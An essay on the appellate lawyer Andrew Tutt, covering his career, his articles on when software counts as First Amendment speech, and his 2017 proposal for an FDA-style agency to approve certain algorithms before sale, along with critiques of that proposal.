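# Andrew Tutt: lawyer, litigator and author of "An FDA for Algorithms"

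## Education, government service and the move to appellate practice

Andrew Tutt is an American appellate lawyer at Arnold & Porter in Washington, D.C. He has argued four cases before the US Supreme Court and won all of them. In debates on AI regulation, though, he is known for his 2017 law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. He proposed that certain algorithms should need a federal agency's approval before being sold or distributed, much as new medicines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

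Tutt defined an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer can execute. He thought most algorithms were harmless but worried about a small class that is complex, opaque and dangerous. These are mainly machine-learning algorithms, which learn from data how to do a task instead of following steps that a programmer wrote.

Tutt trained as an engineer and then as a lawyer. He had already written about software and free speech, in 2012 and 2014, when "An FDA for Algorithms" came out. He was then a lawyer at the Justice Department. He now argues appeals for a living, and none of his full-time jobs has been in technology policy.

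Arnold & Porter's biography of Tutt is the fullest account of his career, but it also serves to promote him. It gives years for his two degrees but not for his jobs. Dates for the jobs have to come from other sources, such as author notes in law reviews and the firm's press releases.

### Duke, Yerevan and Yale

Tutt graduated from Duke University in 2009 with a bachelor of science degree and majors in biomedical engineering, economics and mathematics. Biomedical engineers design medical devices, many of which the FDA reviews before they reach the market. He then spent a year in Yerevan, Armenia, working for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. He received his law degree (JD) from Yale in 2013. A JD normally takes three years, which puts his year in Armenia at about 2009 to 2010.

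At Yale, Tutt was an articles editor of *The Yale Law Journal*. Students run most American law reviews, choosing which manuscripts to print, including those by senior professors, and editing them line by line. An articles editor therefore reads a lot of new legal scholarship and must judge its quality quickly. The firm also says he won several prizes for legal writing.

After graduating, he was a visiting fellow of the law school's Information Society Project, which studies law and technology. In the author's note to *The New Speech* (2014), an article on search engines, social networks and the First Amendment, he listed that fellowship and described himself as an associate in the Washington office of Gibson Dunn, a large international law firm.

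Tutt had started at Gibson Dunn by October 2013, when a contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy mentioned the job in a post called *The Ubiquity of Andrew Tutt*. The blogger, who had never met him, named five of his pieces, on subjects from treaty interpretation to "blighted" property, and counted five others that he had posted online that year. The blogger thought one piece, on the philosophy of law, was "utterly wrong!" but admired his "astounding pace". Tutt continued to publish outside technology law, including *The Revisability Principle* in the *UC Law Journal* (2015).

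Arnold & Porter's biography of Tutt omits his job at Gibson Dunn. *Arnold & Porter Kaye Scholer LLP*, a profile for the careers publisher Vault, describes the employer only as "a large international Washington, DC law firm". The job was probably short, because Tutt was working for a judge by the autumn of 2014.

### Clerking on the D.C. Circuit

The judge was Cornelia Pillard, of the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Most federal cases begin in a trial court, called a district court. The losing side may appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, and after that it can usually only ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, which the Court seldom agrees to do. The D.C. Circuit hears an outsized share of the disputes over what federal agencies may do. It was a good place for Tutt, who would soon propose a new agency, to see how existing ones fare when companies or citizens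 take them to court.

A law clerk is a judge's legal assistant, usually a recent graduate appointed for about a year. Before a hearing, the clerk reads the two sides' written arguments, called briefs, checks whether the precedents support the lawyers' claims about them, and often writes the judge a memorandum on the hard points. Afterwards the clerk may help draft the opinion, but the judge makes the decision. In the same Vault guide, Sally Pei, a colleague of Tutt's in appellate practice, recommended clerking because clerks learn at first hand how judges think and see many styles of written and spoken advocacy.

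Pillard joined the D.C. Circuit in December 2013, according to the court's page *Cornelia T.L. Pillard*, so Tutt cannot have started clerking for her straight after graduating that year. He described himself as her clerk, and still as a Yale visiting fellow, in the author's note to *A Fragment on Legal Innovation* (2014), an essay on lawyers as inventors of legal devices. The printer's stamp is dated 9 October 2014. Clerkships commonly begin in late summer, so he may have served from 2014 to 2015, but this is a guess based on custom.

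Tutt next worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, where Pillard had been a deputy assistant attorney general from 1998 to 2000.

### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives legal advice to the president and federal agencies. In his study *The Office of Legal Counsel*, the political scientist Billy Monroe calls it the president's law firm and repeats a description of it as "the most important government office you've never heard of".

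OLC's influence comes from the questions it receives. When two agencies disagree about the meaning of a statute or regulation, they can take the dispute to OLC, whose answer is authoritative within the executive branch. According to Mittal (2015), writing in the *Harvard Law & Policy Review*, OLC's lawyers also draft the attorney general's formal opinions and write their own, some of which never become public. They give oral advice and review pending legislation and every executive order for constitutionality. Most are generalists who do not spend their careers there.

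Tutt was an attorney-adviser, the usual title for the office's staff lawyers, who research the questions and draft the answers. Unlike litigators, they have no opponent arguing the other side before a judge, and their client wants to know what the law allows before acting.

Tutt's exact dates at OLC are uncertain. In the author's note to *An FDA for Algorithms*, published in 2017, he gave attorney-adviser as his current post. One of the article's footnotes cites a news story of 4 January 2017 about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, so he or his editors were still working on the text that month. If the author's note was equally current, he was at OLC into early 2017. He must have arrived after October 2014, when he was still clerking, and quite possibly in 2015.

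Tutt also wrote in the note that the views were "the author's only" and did not necessarily reflect those of the Justice Department or OLC. Government lawyers routinely add such a disclaimer when they publish, but it matters here because the proposal came from a Justice Department lawyer, and readers could easily mistake it for a government plan, which it was not.

Tutt's proposal seems to have grown out of an academic circle around Yale that he had belonged to since his first year out of law school. In the acknowledgements, he thanked the participants in "Unlocking the Black Box", a 2016 conference at Yale Law School, and singled out three people, including Jack Balkin, the Yale professor who founded the Information Society Project, and Frank Pasquale, a law professor who had written a book on secret algorithms in finance and on the internet. He had already thanked Balkin in *The New Speech*.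 His day job may have improved his understanding of how agencies work, but he did not credit it with the idea.

### Arnold & Porter

Tutt later moved to Arnold & Porter, which has over a thousand lawyers and a specialist appeals group. The earliest definite date for his work there comes from the legal news service Law360, whose page *Andrew T. Tutt (Washington, DC)* lists him as an Arnold & Porter lawyer in an April 2020 case, representing an immigrant detained in Louisiana.

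Tutt had almost certainly been at Arnold & Porter for some time by then. The firm lists *Segura v. Sessions* among his cases, in which he won the release of a client whom the government had detained for more than two years during deportation proceedings. Such a suit ordinarily names the current attorney general, and Jeff Sessions held that office from February 2017 to November 2018. If Tutt handled the case at the firm, as the listing implies, he had arrived by about 2018.

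The firm called Tutt a senior associate in July 2022, after his first Supreme Court victory, in *Tutt Featured in 'Supreme Court Q&A' in The National Law Journal* (2022). It still did so in October 2023, in *The National Law Journal Legal Awards 2023 Names Appellate & Supreme Court Practice* (2023), when he had won three cases at the Court. This is unusual for an associate, because most lawyers who argue before the justices are partners, government attorneys or professors, and many good appellate lawyers never get the chance.

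Two months later, on 18 December, Arnold & Porter (2023) announced that it had elected Tutt counsel, effective 1 January 2024. At a large American firm, counsel is a senior position between associate and partner. Some lawyers stay in it and others move up. Tutt was not among the new partners Arnold & Porter (2024) named in December 2024, or among the twelve Arnold & Porter (2026) named in February 2026, although one of the twelve had become counsel a year after him. Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, also calls him counsel and lists him as "Up and Coming" in appellate law. Counsel is therefore the latest title the firm has announced for him, and he held it when he won his fourth Supreme Court case, in 2025.

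An appellate lawyer usually takes over a case from a trial lawyer after the lower court has ruled. An appeal has no jury and no witnesses. The judges review the record from the lower court to decide whether it made a mistake, usually one of law. The lawyers try to persuade them through briefs and then in a short hearing, where the judges interrupt with questions.

A client may bring in an appellate lawyer while a case is still in the lower court, because courts of appeals generally refuse to consider a point that nobody raised at trial. Tutt told Vault that he advises clients on how to preserve an issue for a later appeal or, if they have won on it, how to protect the ruling from attack.

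He said in the same interview that he had always wanted to do this. He preferred building arguments from "text, precedent, and history" to the drama of trials and the slog of investigations, and he still thought an appeal was "the most fun you can have in the law". He spends most of his time reading cases and writing. Before an important hearing he holds several moot courts, rehearsals in which colleagues play the judges, to find weaknesses in his case. For the Supreme Court he also writes out word-for-word answers to the questions he most expects, and keeps them at the lectern if he has not memorized them. By the time of the interview he had led appeals in ten of the thirteen federal courts of appeals, and according to Arnold & Porter's biography he has now done so in all thirteen.

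When asked whom he represents, Tutt named companies, non-profit organisations, victims of civil rights abuses, criminal defendants and prisoners. This range is normal for a litigator, and it makes his briefs poor evidence of his own beliefs, since each brief makes the best case for the client. His articles are better evidence because he wrote them on his own behalf.

The Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists Tutt in connection with a session on the administrative state, meaning the federal agencies and their powers, at its 2023 national convention. The listing does not establish that he shares the society's views. The society states that a listing implies no endorsement or other relationship, and it invites many speakers who disagree with it. Tutt had already proposed creating a new federal agency in "An FDA for Algorithms".

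## When software counts as speech: the articles of 2012 and 2014

Tutt's first two articles on software dealt with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test, whereas an ordinary business regulation needs only a rational basis, which nearly all have. So if a program or what it displays is speech, most attempts to regulate it are vulnerable in court, even if they are good policy.

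In *Software Speech*, a short essay for the online edition of the *Stanford Law Review*, Tutt (2012) asked when software deserves First Amendment protection. In *When is software speech protected by the First Amendment?*, Blackman (2012) introduced him to blog readers as a third-year student at Yale and expected the question to spread: "Google search results are just the beginning."

### The quarrel over Google

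In 2012, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was looking into complaints that Google ranked its own services above those of competitors, Google commissioned a constitutional defence. In *Google First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, Volokh and Falk (2012) compared a search engine to a newspaper editor who decides which stories go at the top of the front page. Although an algorithm does the sorting, they argued, it applies its engineers' judgment about what users will find useful. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court had held that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had attacked. Volokh and Falk concluded that, by the same reasoning, antitrust law could not make Google rearrange its results.

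Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, disagreed in *The New York Times* that June. He granted that Google somewhat resembles other providers of answers, including Socrates. But he argued that programs are tools, whereas "Socrates was a man who died for his views" (quoted in Rottman, 2012, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Speech?*). Wu thought that protecting a computer's "speech" did little to protect people from censors. Masnick (2012) replied in *Speech-Via-Algorithm Is Still Speech, And Censoring It Is Still Censorship* that free speech rights belong to the companies that own printing presses and likewise to the people who program computers. A Cato Institute post made much the same point about films and video games, and left open the hard question of truly autonomous AI speakers.

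Tutt thought that each side had the doctrine "only half right". In his view, Wu's definition might strip an idea of protection merely because it passed through a digital device, while the other side's would prevent the government from ever regulating software. The second criticism fits Masnick, whom Tutt cited for it, better than it fits the white paper. Volokh and Falk allowed that a state could probably impose liability for a web page that carries a virus. They also accepted rulings that treat aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that pilots simply follow charts, whereas people read search results at leisure and often with some scepticism.

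### Two tests from one term

Tutt traced the confusion to two Supreme Court rulings of June 2011. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. It first held that games are speech because they convey ideas, both through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world.

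Comparing software with older media works for a game with a story, but Tutt objected that it gives no answer for a search engine or any other program with no predecessor outside computing. He also doubted that the justices were well placed to decide how broadly to define a class such as "search engines" or "operating systems", which a court must do before it can compare that class with older media.

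*Sorrell v. IMS Health* concerned a Vermont law against selling or using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing. The Court struck that down too, and referred in passing to "the rule that information is speech". But it found only "a strong argument" that prescription records are speech, and said it need not consider the exception Vermont wanted. Tutt argued that the rule, taken literally, would fully protect any program that stores, finds or passes on information, which is nearly every program.

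His best-known example is the judgment against Microsoft for shutting Netscape's web browser out of Windows. If Windows is Microsoft's speech, the choice of browser is an editorial choice, and the government should have lost. Apple's refusal to allow Adobe Flash on the iPhone would also be speech. Tutt considered these results absurd and therefore concluded that the rule was wrong.

The Microsoft example supports his argument slightly less than he wanted. Volokh and Falk accept that antitrust law reaches the business conduct of speakers, and cite a case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a newspaper that refused advertisements from firms that also advertised on a rival radio station. Much of the case against Microsoft concerned restrictive contracts with computer makers, which were much like the newspaper's refusals. But part of it concerned the design of Windows, and that part is a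 real problem for anyone who thinks that choosing what goes into a software product is always speech.

### A urinal and a game that is not a game

Tutt wanted courts to ask what place a kind of program has in the culture and what it would mean for society to treat it as speech, instead of asking what the program resembles or contains.

A urinal in a washroom is plumbing, but the same urinal in an art gallery is art, and therefore speech, because of the gallery, the artist and what people understand by both. Tutt thinks that if an independent developer released a video game that only flashed the words "this is not a game", it would be expressive too. It would have no plot or characters and convey almost no information, but people recognise video games as a medium in which somebody is trying to express something. He holds the same view of a pamphlet handed out on a street corner, even if its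 pages are blank.

Operating systems, word processors and search engines have no such standing, he argued, and then added: "At least not yet."

The problem with the cultural test is that in a lawsuit a judge must decide which media have gained recognition. The urinal is an awkward example, because it might not have counted as art under this test in 1917, the year Marcel Duchamp made it famous. He submitted it to a New York exhibition, and the organisers declined to display it. Film is a more serious case. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that films were a business and not part of the press, and it did not reverse that position until 1952. A test that depends on recognition protects a medium least when it is new, which is often when officials are most nervous about it. The test is also open to Tutt's own complaint about *Brown*, because a court must still choose whether to ask about "search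 engines", "websites" or "software".

Tutt's partial answer was a middle tier of protection. Courts already apply a weaker test than strict scrutiny to commercial speech such as advertising, where the government needs a substantial interest and a law that fits it reasonably well. Tutt proposed a similar category called "software speech", with "a modicum of heightened scrutiny" for all software, so that even an unrecognised medium would have some protection. He did not say how much scrutiny a modicum is, which leaves the strength of that protection unclear.

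### From search results to platforms

By 2014 Tutt had changed his mind about *Sorrell*. In the essay he had written that the Court "could not possibly have literally meant what it said". In *The New Speech*, an article of more than sixty pages, he quoted that sentence and rejected it. He had reread the lower court's opinions and found the judges divided over two earlier cases about whether software is speech. He inferred that judges and litigants had understood what the ruling would mean for computers. He now treated the broad reading of the ruling as the law and considered it dangerous.

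Tutt saw the danger in platforms, which can treat each user separately. A platform can decide what one person sees and who receives what that person says, without either side noticing. Tutt admitted that people had raised the alarm about the telegraph, radio and television and had been wrong "countless times", but he thought this ability was new. He also thought that leaving a platform would not help much, because speakers gather where listeners already are. At the time, Google had 67% of the American search market and Facebook had a billion active users.

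Many of his examples involve no censor. During the Occupy Wall Street protests, the movement's hashtag never made Twitter's list of trends because the algorithm favoured sudden novelty. Google's advertising system cut off a literary magazine over a short story it classed as pornography. Facebook deleted a Courbet painting, a photograph of a gay kiss and posts from conservative pages. Tutt took most of these cases from the press, some of it partisan, and Facebook apologised for several of them. The cases show that platforms make mistakes that matter to people, but not how often.

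Tutt gave the most attention to the case of Karen Beth Young, who has bipolar disorder and had 5,000 Facebook friends. Facebook told her she had reached its limit and must convert her account to a public figure's. She started a petition against the limit, and Facebook disabled her account. After emails and phone calls, she drove from the East Coast to the company's headquarters, where she met a receptionist who would not give a name. She sued without a lawyer and lost. The court held that the First Amendment does not bind Facebook, because it is not the government, and that Facebook is not a "place of public accommodation" under disability law.

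Even if Young had got past those two obstacles, she would have faced others. She had signed Facebook's terms of service, and a federal statute protects platforms that remove material in good faith. A court might also have treated Facebook's decision to exclude her as Facebook's own speech. Congress and the states could remove most of these obstacles, but not the last one.

### The Lochner comparison and five kinds of law

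In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Courts used the same idea against other labour laws until 1937. Tutt thought judges were about to repeat the mistake with speech by extending a freedom meant for individuals to institutions far more powerful than any individual, which would keep legislatures from dealing with a new kind of society. By his estimate, the first mistake had caused more than thirty years' delay. Justice Stephen Breyer had warned in dissent that *Sorrell* "reawakens *Lochner*", and Tutt ended his article with that phrase.

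The Constitution explicitly protects freedom of speech but does not mention a general freedom of contract, so judges have a better reason to resist limits on speech. Tutt replied that earlier justices valued speech as a means for people to persuade and be persuaded, and that they had accepted laws which served that purpose. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), for example, the Court refused to let a news agency use the First Amendment to defend restricting the spread of news.

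The title and framing come from *The New Property*, which the Yale law professor Charles Reich published in 1964. In the abstract, Tutt compared digital speech with property at that time. Reich feared that people who depended on welfare payments and licences would be at the government's mercy, and wanted courts to protect them from it. Tutt was worried about dependence on companies instead, and wanted courts to let the government intervene.

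Specifically, he listed five kinds of law that should escape strict scrutiny when they apply to platforms as powerful as Google or Facebook:

- laws that make a platform follow some fair procedure before it deletes a user's account or posts
- laws that forbid it to discriminate by viewpoint
- laws that make it explain how its ranking algorithms work
- limits on gathering, transferring and selling users' data
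- limits on contracts in which users sign away their intellectual property or parts of their identity

This goes well beyond his 2012 essay, in which he argued for more latitude for content-neutral rules. Tutt expected courts to classify all five as content-based. He still wanted strict scrutiny for laws that single people out for their ideas. But he argued that a law that stops a company from restraining other people's speech adds to liberty, and that courts should weigh the speech interests on both sides.

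The second item is the weak one. To enforce a rule against viewpoint discrimination, an official must decide whether a platform removed a post for its opinion or for harassment, which gives the government the kind of power over speech that the First Amendment is supposed to deny it. Tutt quoted the opposing view fairly. Christopher Yoo, a law professor who also regarded intermediaries as a normal part of online life, wrote in 2010 that, under precedent, it does not matter which private company fills the role. But between private and government censorship, he wrote, "the choice should always favor the former over the latter".

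Tutt's own article contained evidence for Yoo's side. After WikiLeaks published American government secrets, companies cut off its hosting and funds under official pressure, without any new law. Tutt also complained that the FTC was regulating speech as "deception" and "unfairness", largely without review by the courts. He concluded that regulation should be open about the speech issues it raises. One could as easily conclude that officials who behave like this should not get more power over platforms.

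### The law since 2014

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws against what their legislators saw as censorship of conservatives. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and both states required platforms to explain removals. These rules cover much of the first three items on Tutt's list.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full scope. But the majority also said that a platform engages in expression when it curates a feed by its own standards, and that a state may not adjust the mix for balance. It relied on *Tornillo* and the cases that followed it, as Volokh and Falk had done twelve years earlier. It said Texas's rule, as applied to such feeds, would fail even intermediate scrutiny. A middle tier like the one Tutt proposed in 2012 would therefore probably not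 have saved the rule. The duty to explain removals is more likely to survive, because the Court left it to a more lenient test.

*Moody* did not settle the matter for every algorithm. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked separately whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide what is hateful. Later that year, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* in *Anderson v. TikTok*. It reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, TikTok cannot claim the immunity that Congress gave platforms for other people's speech.

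Wu's question is harder to answer for chatbots, since no engineer chooses their words. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's death go forward. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words generated by a language model should qualify. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The ruling is preliminary and binds no other court, but it shows that the idea that "information is speech" has not prevailed everywhere, as Tutt feared it would.

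### How Tutt came to algorithm regulation

"An FDA for Algorithms" mentions neither article and does not discuss the First Amendment. How Tutt moved from software as speech to the regulation of algorithms has to be inferred from footnotes and acknowledgements.

The articles of 2012 and 2014 show that Tutt knew the work of the circle around Yale years before he thanked it in 2017. In 2012 he cited Jack Balkin's theory of digital speech and a blog post by Frank Pasquale on search engines. In 2014 he credited a workshop for free speech scholars with helping to refine *The New Speech*. The 2017 article's discussion of transparency draws on Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society*. Tutt had therefore been reading Balkin and Pasquale for about four years by the time of the "Unlocking the Black Box" conference, which probably helped him develop the proposal but cannot have been his introduction to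 the subject.

Some of the ideas also carried over to the 2017 proposal. In 2014 he already wanted platforms to explain their algorithms, and he worried that algorithms distort speech in ways their programmers "could never have foreseen and did not intend". Unpredictability became central to the 2017 proposal, which covered physical and financial harm as well as harm to speech. He kept much less of his distrust of broad agency discretion.

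Tutt's later work raised the same constitutional problem. In 2014 he had cited *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In 2017 Tutt proposed that some algorithms should need the government's approval before distribution, but he did not say how the proposal would survive a similar challenge.

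## Approval before sale: the argument of "An FDA for Algorithms"

Tutt posted a draft of "An FDA for Algorithms" in March 2016 on SSRN, an online archive where legal scholars share work before publication. The *Administrative Law Review* printed the final version in 2017, while he was at the Office of Legal Counsel.

Tutt begins both abstracts by claiming that criminal law and tort law (the law of lawsuits over injuries) "will prove no match" for the problems algorithms raise. In the draft abstract, he called for a "federal consumer protection agency" that could sort algorithms into categories, keep them off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. In the published abstract, he required approval only for "certain classes of new algorithms" and added that applicants must guard against harmful misuse and that the agency should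 work with industry on standards. The body of the article still includes all the powers in the draft, so the proposal changed less than its presentation.

Tutt cited precedents for the idea. The law professor Ryan Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission in 2014, and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl had proposed "An FDA for Financial Innovation" in 2013. Tutt took his test for when a product needs a safety agency from Posner and Weyl. Under that test, a product needs one when buyers cannot judge it without experts, its failures become known slowly, and those failures can be very harmful.

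### Why blame is hard to place

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions using more than 8,000 features, most of which its programmers chose and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned its own features by playing against itself for 72 hours, and evaluated positions about as well as the best hand-tuned programs. No one wrote Giraffe's rules for evaluating positions, so a programmer can't look up the one that caused a bad move.

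Tutt therefore proposed two measures of an algorithm. Predictability is how hard its outputs are to foresee, and explainability is how hard they are to explain afterwards. His best example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto". Its engineers suggested that the cause might be the little weight it gave to categories, the existence of American towns called Toronto, or the fact that Toronto's baseball team plays in the American League. They did not know which explanation was right and could not readily prevent a repeat. Tutt also described a fatal crash in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, for which there were several competing explanations, and conceded that the algorithm might not have failed at all.

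If engineers cannot explain an error, courts will struggle too. Tutt thought responsibility would be hard to measure because nobody has settled what it means for an algorithm to be negligent. A self-driving car, for example, might cause a collision on purpose to avoid a worse one. Harm would also be hard to trace. If a hiring algorithm favours one race, the cause could be a typing error, bad training data, prejudice in the wider society or chance. Responsibility would be hard to assign when one company writes the code, another sells the training data, and a third has its staff confirm each decision.

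Tutt concluded that lawsuits would come too late and be too blunt, especially where an algorithm runs a power grid or assists in surgery. But he did not discuss strict liability, under which American courts already make manufacturers pay for some defective products without proof of negligence. Legislators could extend it to algorithms, which would remove much of the need to measure fault. An agency would face the same difficulty as the courts, because its officials would also have to decide what counts as an error before approving an algorithm.

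### What the agency could do

The agency would begin by classifying algorithms, so that it could leave most of them alone. Tutt offered this scale:

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Follows a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not fully fixed in advance, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a human |
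| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself again and again |

The first three types classify algorithms by how well people understand them and the last two by how capable they are, but none classifies them by danger. A spam filter can be a black box and do little harm, while a simple program that sets a radiation dose can kill. Tutt wanted the agency to consider danger, but his scale gives it no way to do so.

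He also sketched three performance standards. The first would stop a hiring algorithm from underrepresenting any protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours, a figure he adapted from federal employment guidelines. The second would require that investors be given a reliable forecast of how much a trading algorithm's returns will vary. This would warn them about a risky algorithm but not keep it off the market. The third would limit the deaths and injuries a self-driving car may cause.

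The agency could require different degrees of disclosure. Under the least strict rule, an outside body would certify an algorithm's code or training data without revealing trade secrets. A stricter rule would make companies describe how the algorithm works and which errors it is most likely to make, much as listed companies describe their risks to investors. Under the strictest rule, the agency could order the release of technical details and override state trade-secret law.

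Pre-market approval was the most aggressive power Tutt proposed. For some algorithms, the agency could forbid deployment until the company had proved its safety claims. It could also attach conditions, for example by approving a cruise-control algorithm for highways only. Legal sanctions could apply to a company that marketed an unapproved algorithm or a user who used an approved one for an unapproved purpose.

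### What the car standard would take

Under Tutt's sample standard, a self-driving car must be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, "with 95% statistical confidence", and in fewer than 80 injuries over the same distance. He took the figures from federal road statistics for 2012. He did not calculate how much driving it would take to prove that a car meets the standard.

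Suppose fatal accidents happen independently, at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−*rm*). A company with a perfect record reaches 95% confidence once a car exactly at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of doing as well:

*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / (1.13 per 100 million miles) ≈ 265 million miles

A thousand test cars, each driven 50,000 miles a year, would need more than five years to cover the required 265 million miles. A single fatal accident, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 420 million miles. Even a car with half the permitted accident rate could easily fail the test, because it would have only about a 22% chance of covering 265 million miles without a fatal accident.

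No company could prove on public roads, before sale, that its cars meet Tutt's standard for fatal accidents without exposing the public to a large, unapproved fleet. The regulator would have to accept weaker evidence, such as simulations, a limited release or data on injuries, which are about seventy times as common as fatal accidents. Tutt allowed for this by having the agency and the company design the studies together, but he did not say how much weaker the evidence could be.

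### One agency or many

Tutt thought the case for leaving the regulation of algorithms to the states was weak. Algorithms cross state lines easily, and he expected companies to prefer one national standard to fifty. He also expected them to want federal approval to protect them from state rules and later lawsuits. He did not say who would then compensate people injured by an approved algorithm.

The stronger alternative is to let existing federal agencies regulate algorithms in their own fields, such as cars or aircraft. Tutt objected that the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a plane under two sets of rules, and that each agency would have to learn the same lessons separately. He borrowed an argument from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which held that bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little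 motivation to use it, while the FTC was motivated but lacked the power.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson took the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, written after a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. They attacked that year's licensing plans and did not mention Tutt, but most of their objections apply to his proposal. They granted that AI has a common technical core, but argued that a regulator mainly needs knowledge of policing, transport or music, which existing agencies already have. They warned that an agency covering every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator".

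Tutt gave two conflicting answers. He wrote that a central agency would add expertise even if other agencies kept primary control of their fields, which meets the objection fairly well. A few pages later, he wrote that it must have "ultimate authority" over algorithms in every kind of product, which is what Thierer and Chilson feared. His footnotes also support their case. The federal road safety agency had issued guidance on self-driving cars in September 2016, and according to press reports it was considering asking Congress for the power to approve them before sale. Tutt doubted that the road safety agency could acquire the expertise.

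Thierer and Chilson also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Large AI companies could help write rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises the same objection to a more recent licensing plan. Tutt admitted the risk and quoted a scholar's remark that two agencies are harder to capture than one, which is an argument against giving one agency final authority. But he thought dividing authority would more likely lead to "incoherence and inaction".

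Tutt's main response to concerns about innovation was that few algorithms would need approval. He did not say whether an algorithm would need fresh approval after a change, and R Street points out that companies change AI systems weekly or even daily. If fresh approval were required, a self-driving car company might have to drive its 265 million miles again after each update.

Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor, argued in *Administering Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that an "FDA for algorithms" would be of limited use because private companies hold most of the expertise and resources. She proposed governing the data that AI systems need. Tutt may be right that one agency could attract more talent than fifty states or ten agencies, but that does not show it could compete with Google for engineers.

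R Street's last objection is that "algorithms are speech", which raises the First Amendment problem that Tutt left open. The problem is probably manageable for software that steers a car, because a court could treat the approval requirement as ordinary product safety regulation, but it is much harder for a system that produces text.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Tutt bases his case for the FDA as a model partly on history and partly on a similarity between algorithms and drugs. As with algorithms, chemists often cannot predict what a drug will do or explain why it works. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction.

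The history concerns two disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, without testing the mixture on people or animals. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

That law left companies much discretion over testing, and doctors could give patients unapproved drugs if they called it an experiment. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. It had already distributed tens of thousands of doses. The FDA delayed approval for a year because the company's claims did not match the results of even cursory animal trials, and in that time doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed thousands of children worldwide, but only a handful in the United States.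 Congress then set strict rules for clinical trials.

Tutt wanted Congress to act on algorithms before a similar disaster. He expected critics to call this premature, and replied that regulation could go from "too soon" to "too late" almost at once. But in his own account, Congress gave the FDA its main powers only after people had died, and he did not explain why it would act sooner this time. His history also focused on the harms that approval prevented or might have prevented. He acknowledged the worry about innovation but did not count the useful drugs that approval delayed, so his history cannot show whether approval did more good than harm.

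The thalidomide story supports a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. Its researchers like that approval makes companies prove their case before release, but they fear "check-box certification" that distracts from enforcing existing law. The 1938 law shows how this can happen, because it required approval without specifying what counted as good evidence. Tutt's answer was "evidence-based" trials, but apart from his sample standards he said little about what they would test.

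The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote one of the histories of the FDA that Tutt relied on, has doubts about the comparison. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) argued that drug approval works by combining compulsory experiments with a veto. For this to work, he argued, the regulator must be able to identify the product, usually a molecule, and the company that makes it. It must also know roughly what can go wrong and how to estimate the odds. Drug regulators know, for instance, to look for liver damage.

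Carpenter thought the most advanced AI models fit these conditions badly. It is hard to say where the product begins and ends, many people might build such models unobserved, and some harms are so unfamiliar that nobody can put probabilities on them. Tutt's examples fit much better. A self-driving car, for instance, has a known maker, and regulators can count crashes. But Tutt also stressed that people can copy, modify and give away an algorithm's code. This would make approval harder to enforce, though Tutt raised it to show that courts would struggle to assign blame.

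Carpenter suggested that governments might still try parts of an approval system, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields.

Carpenter and the AI Now Institute both cite Tutt as an early advocate of the idea. Scholars remember the article, then, but these citations don't show that it led others to the same view. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a new agency to license powerful AI systems, but no evidence links his request to Tutt.

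### Can the agency be independent?

Tutt wanted the agency to be free of political control. He favoured the design of the CFPB, which then had a single director whom the president could dismiss only for good reason. In October 2016, while he was completing the article, a panel of the D.C. Circuit held that design unconstitutional. Tutt noted the ruling and conceded that an independent agency might need a commission at its head, as the FTC has.

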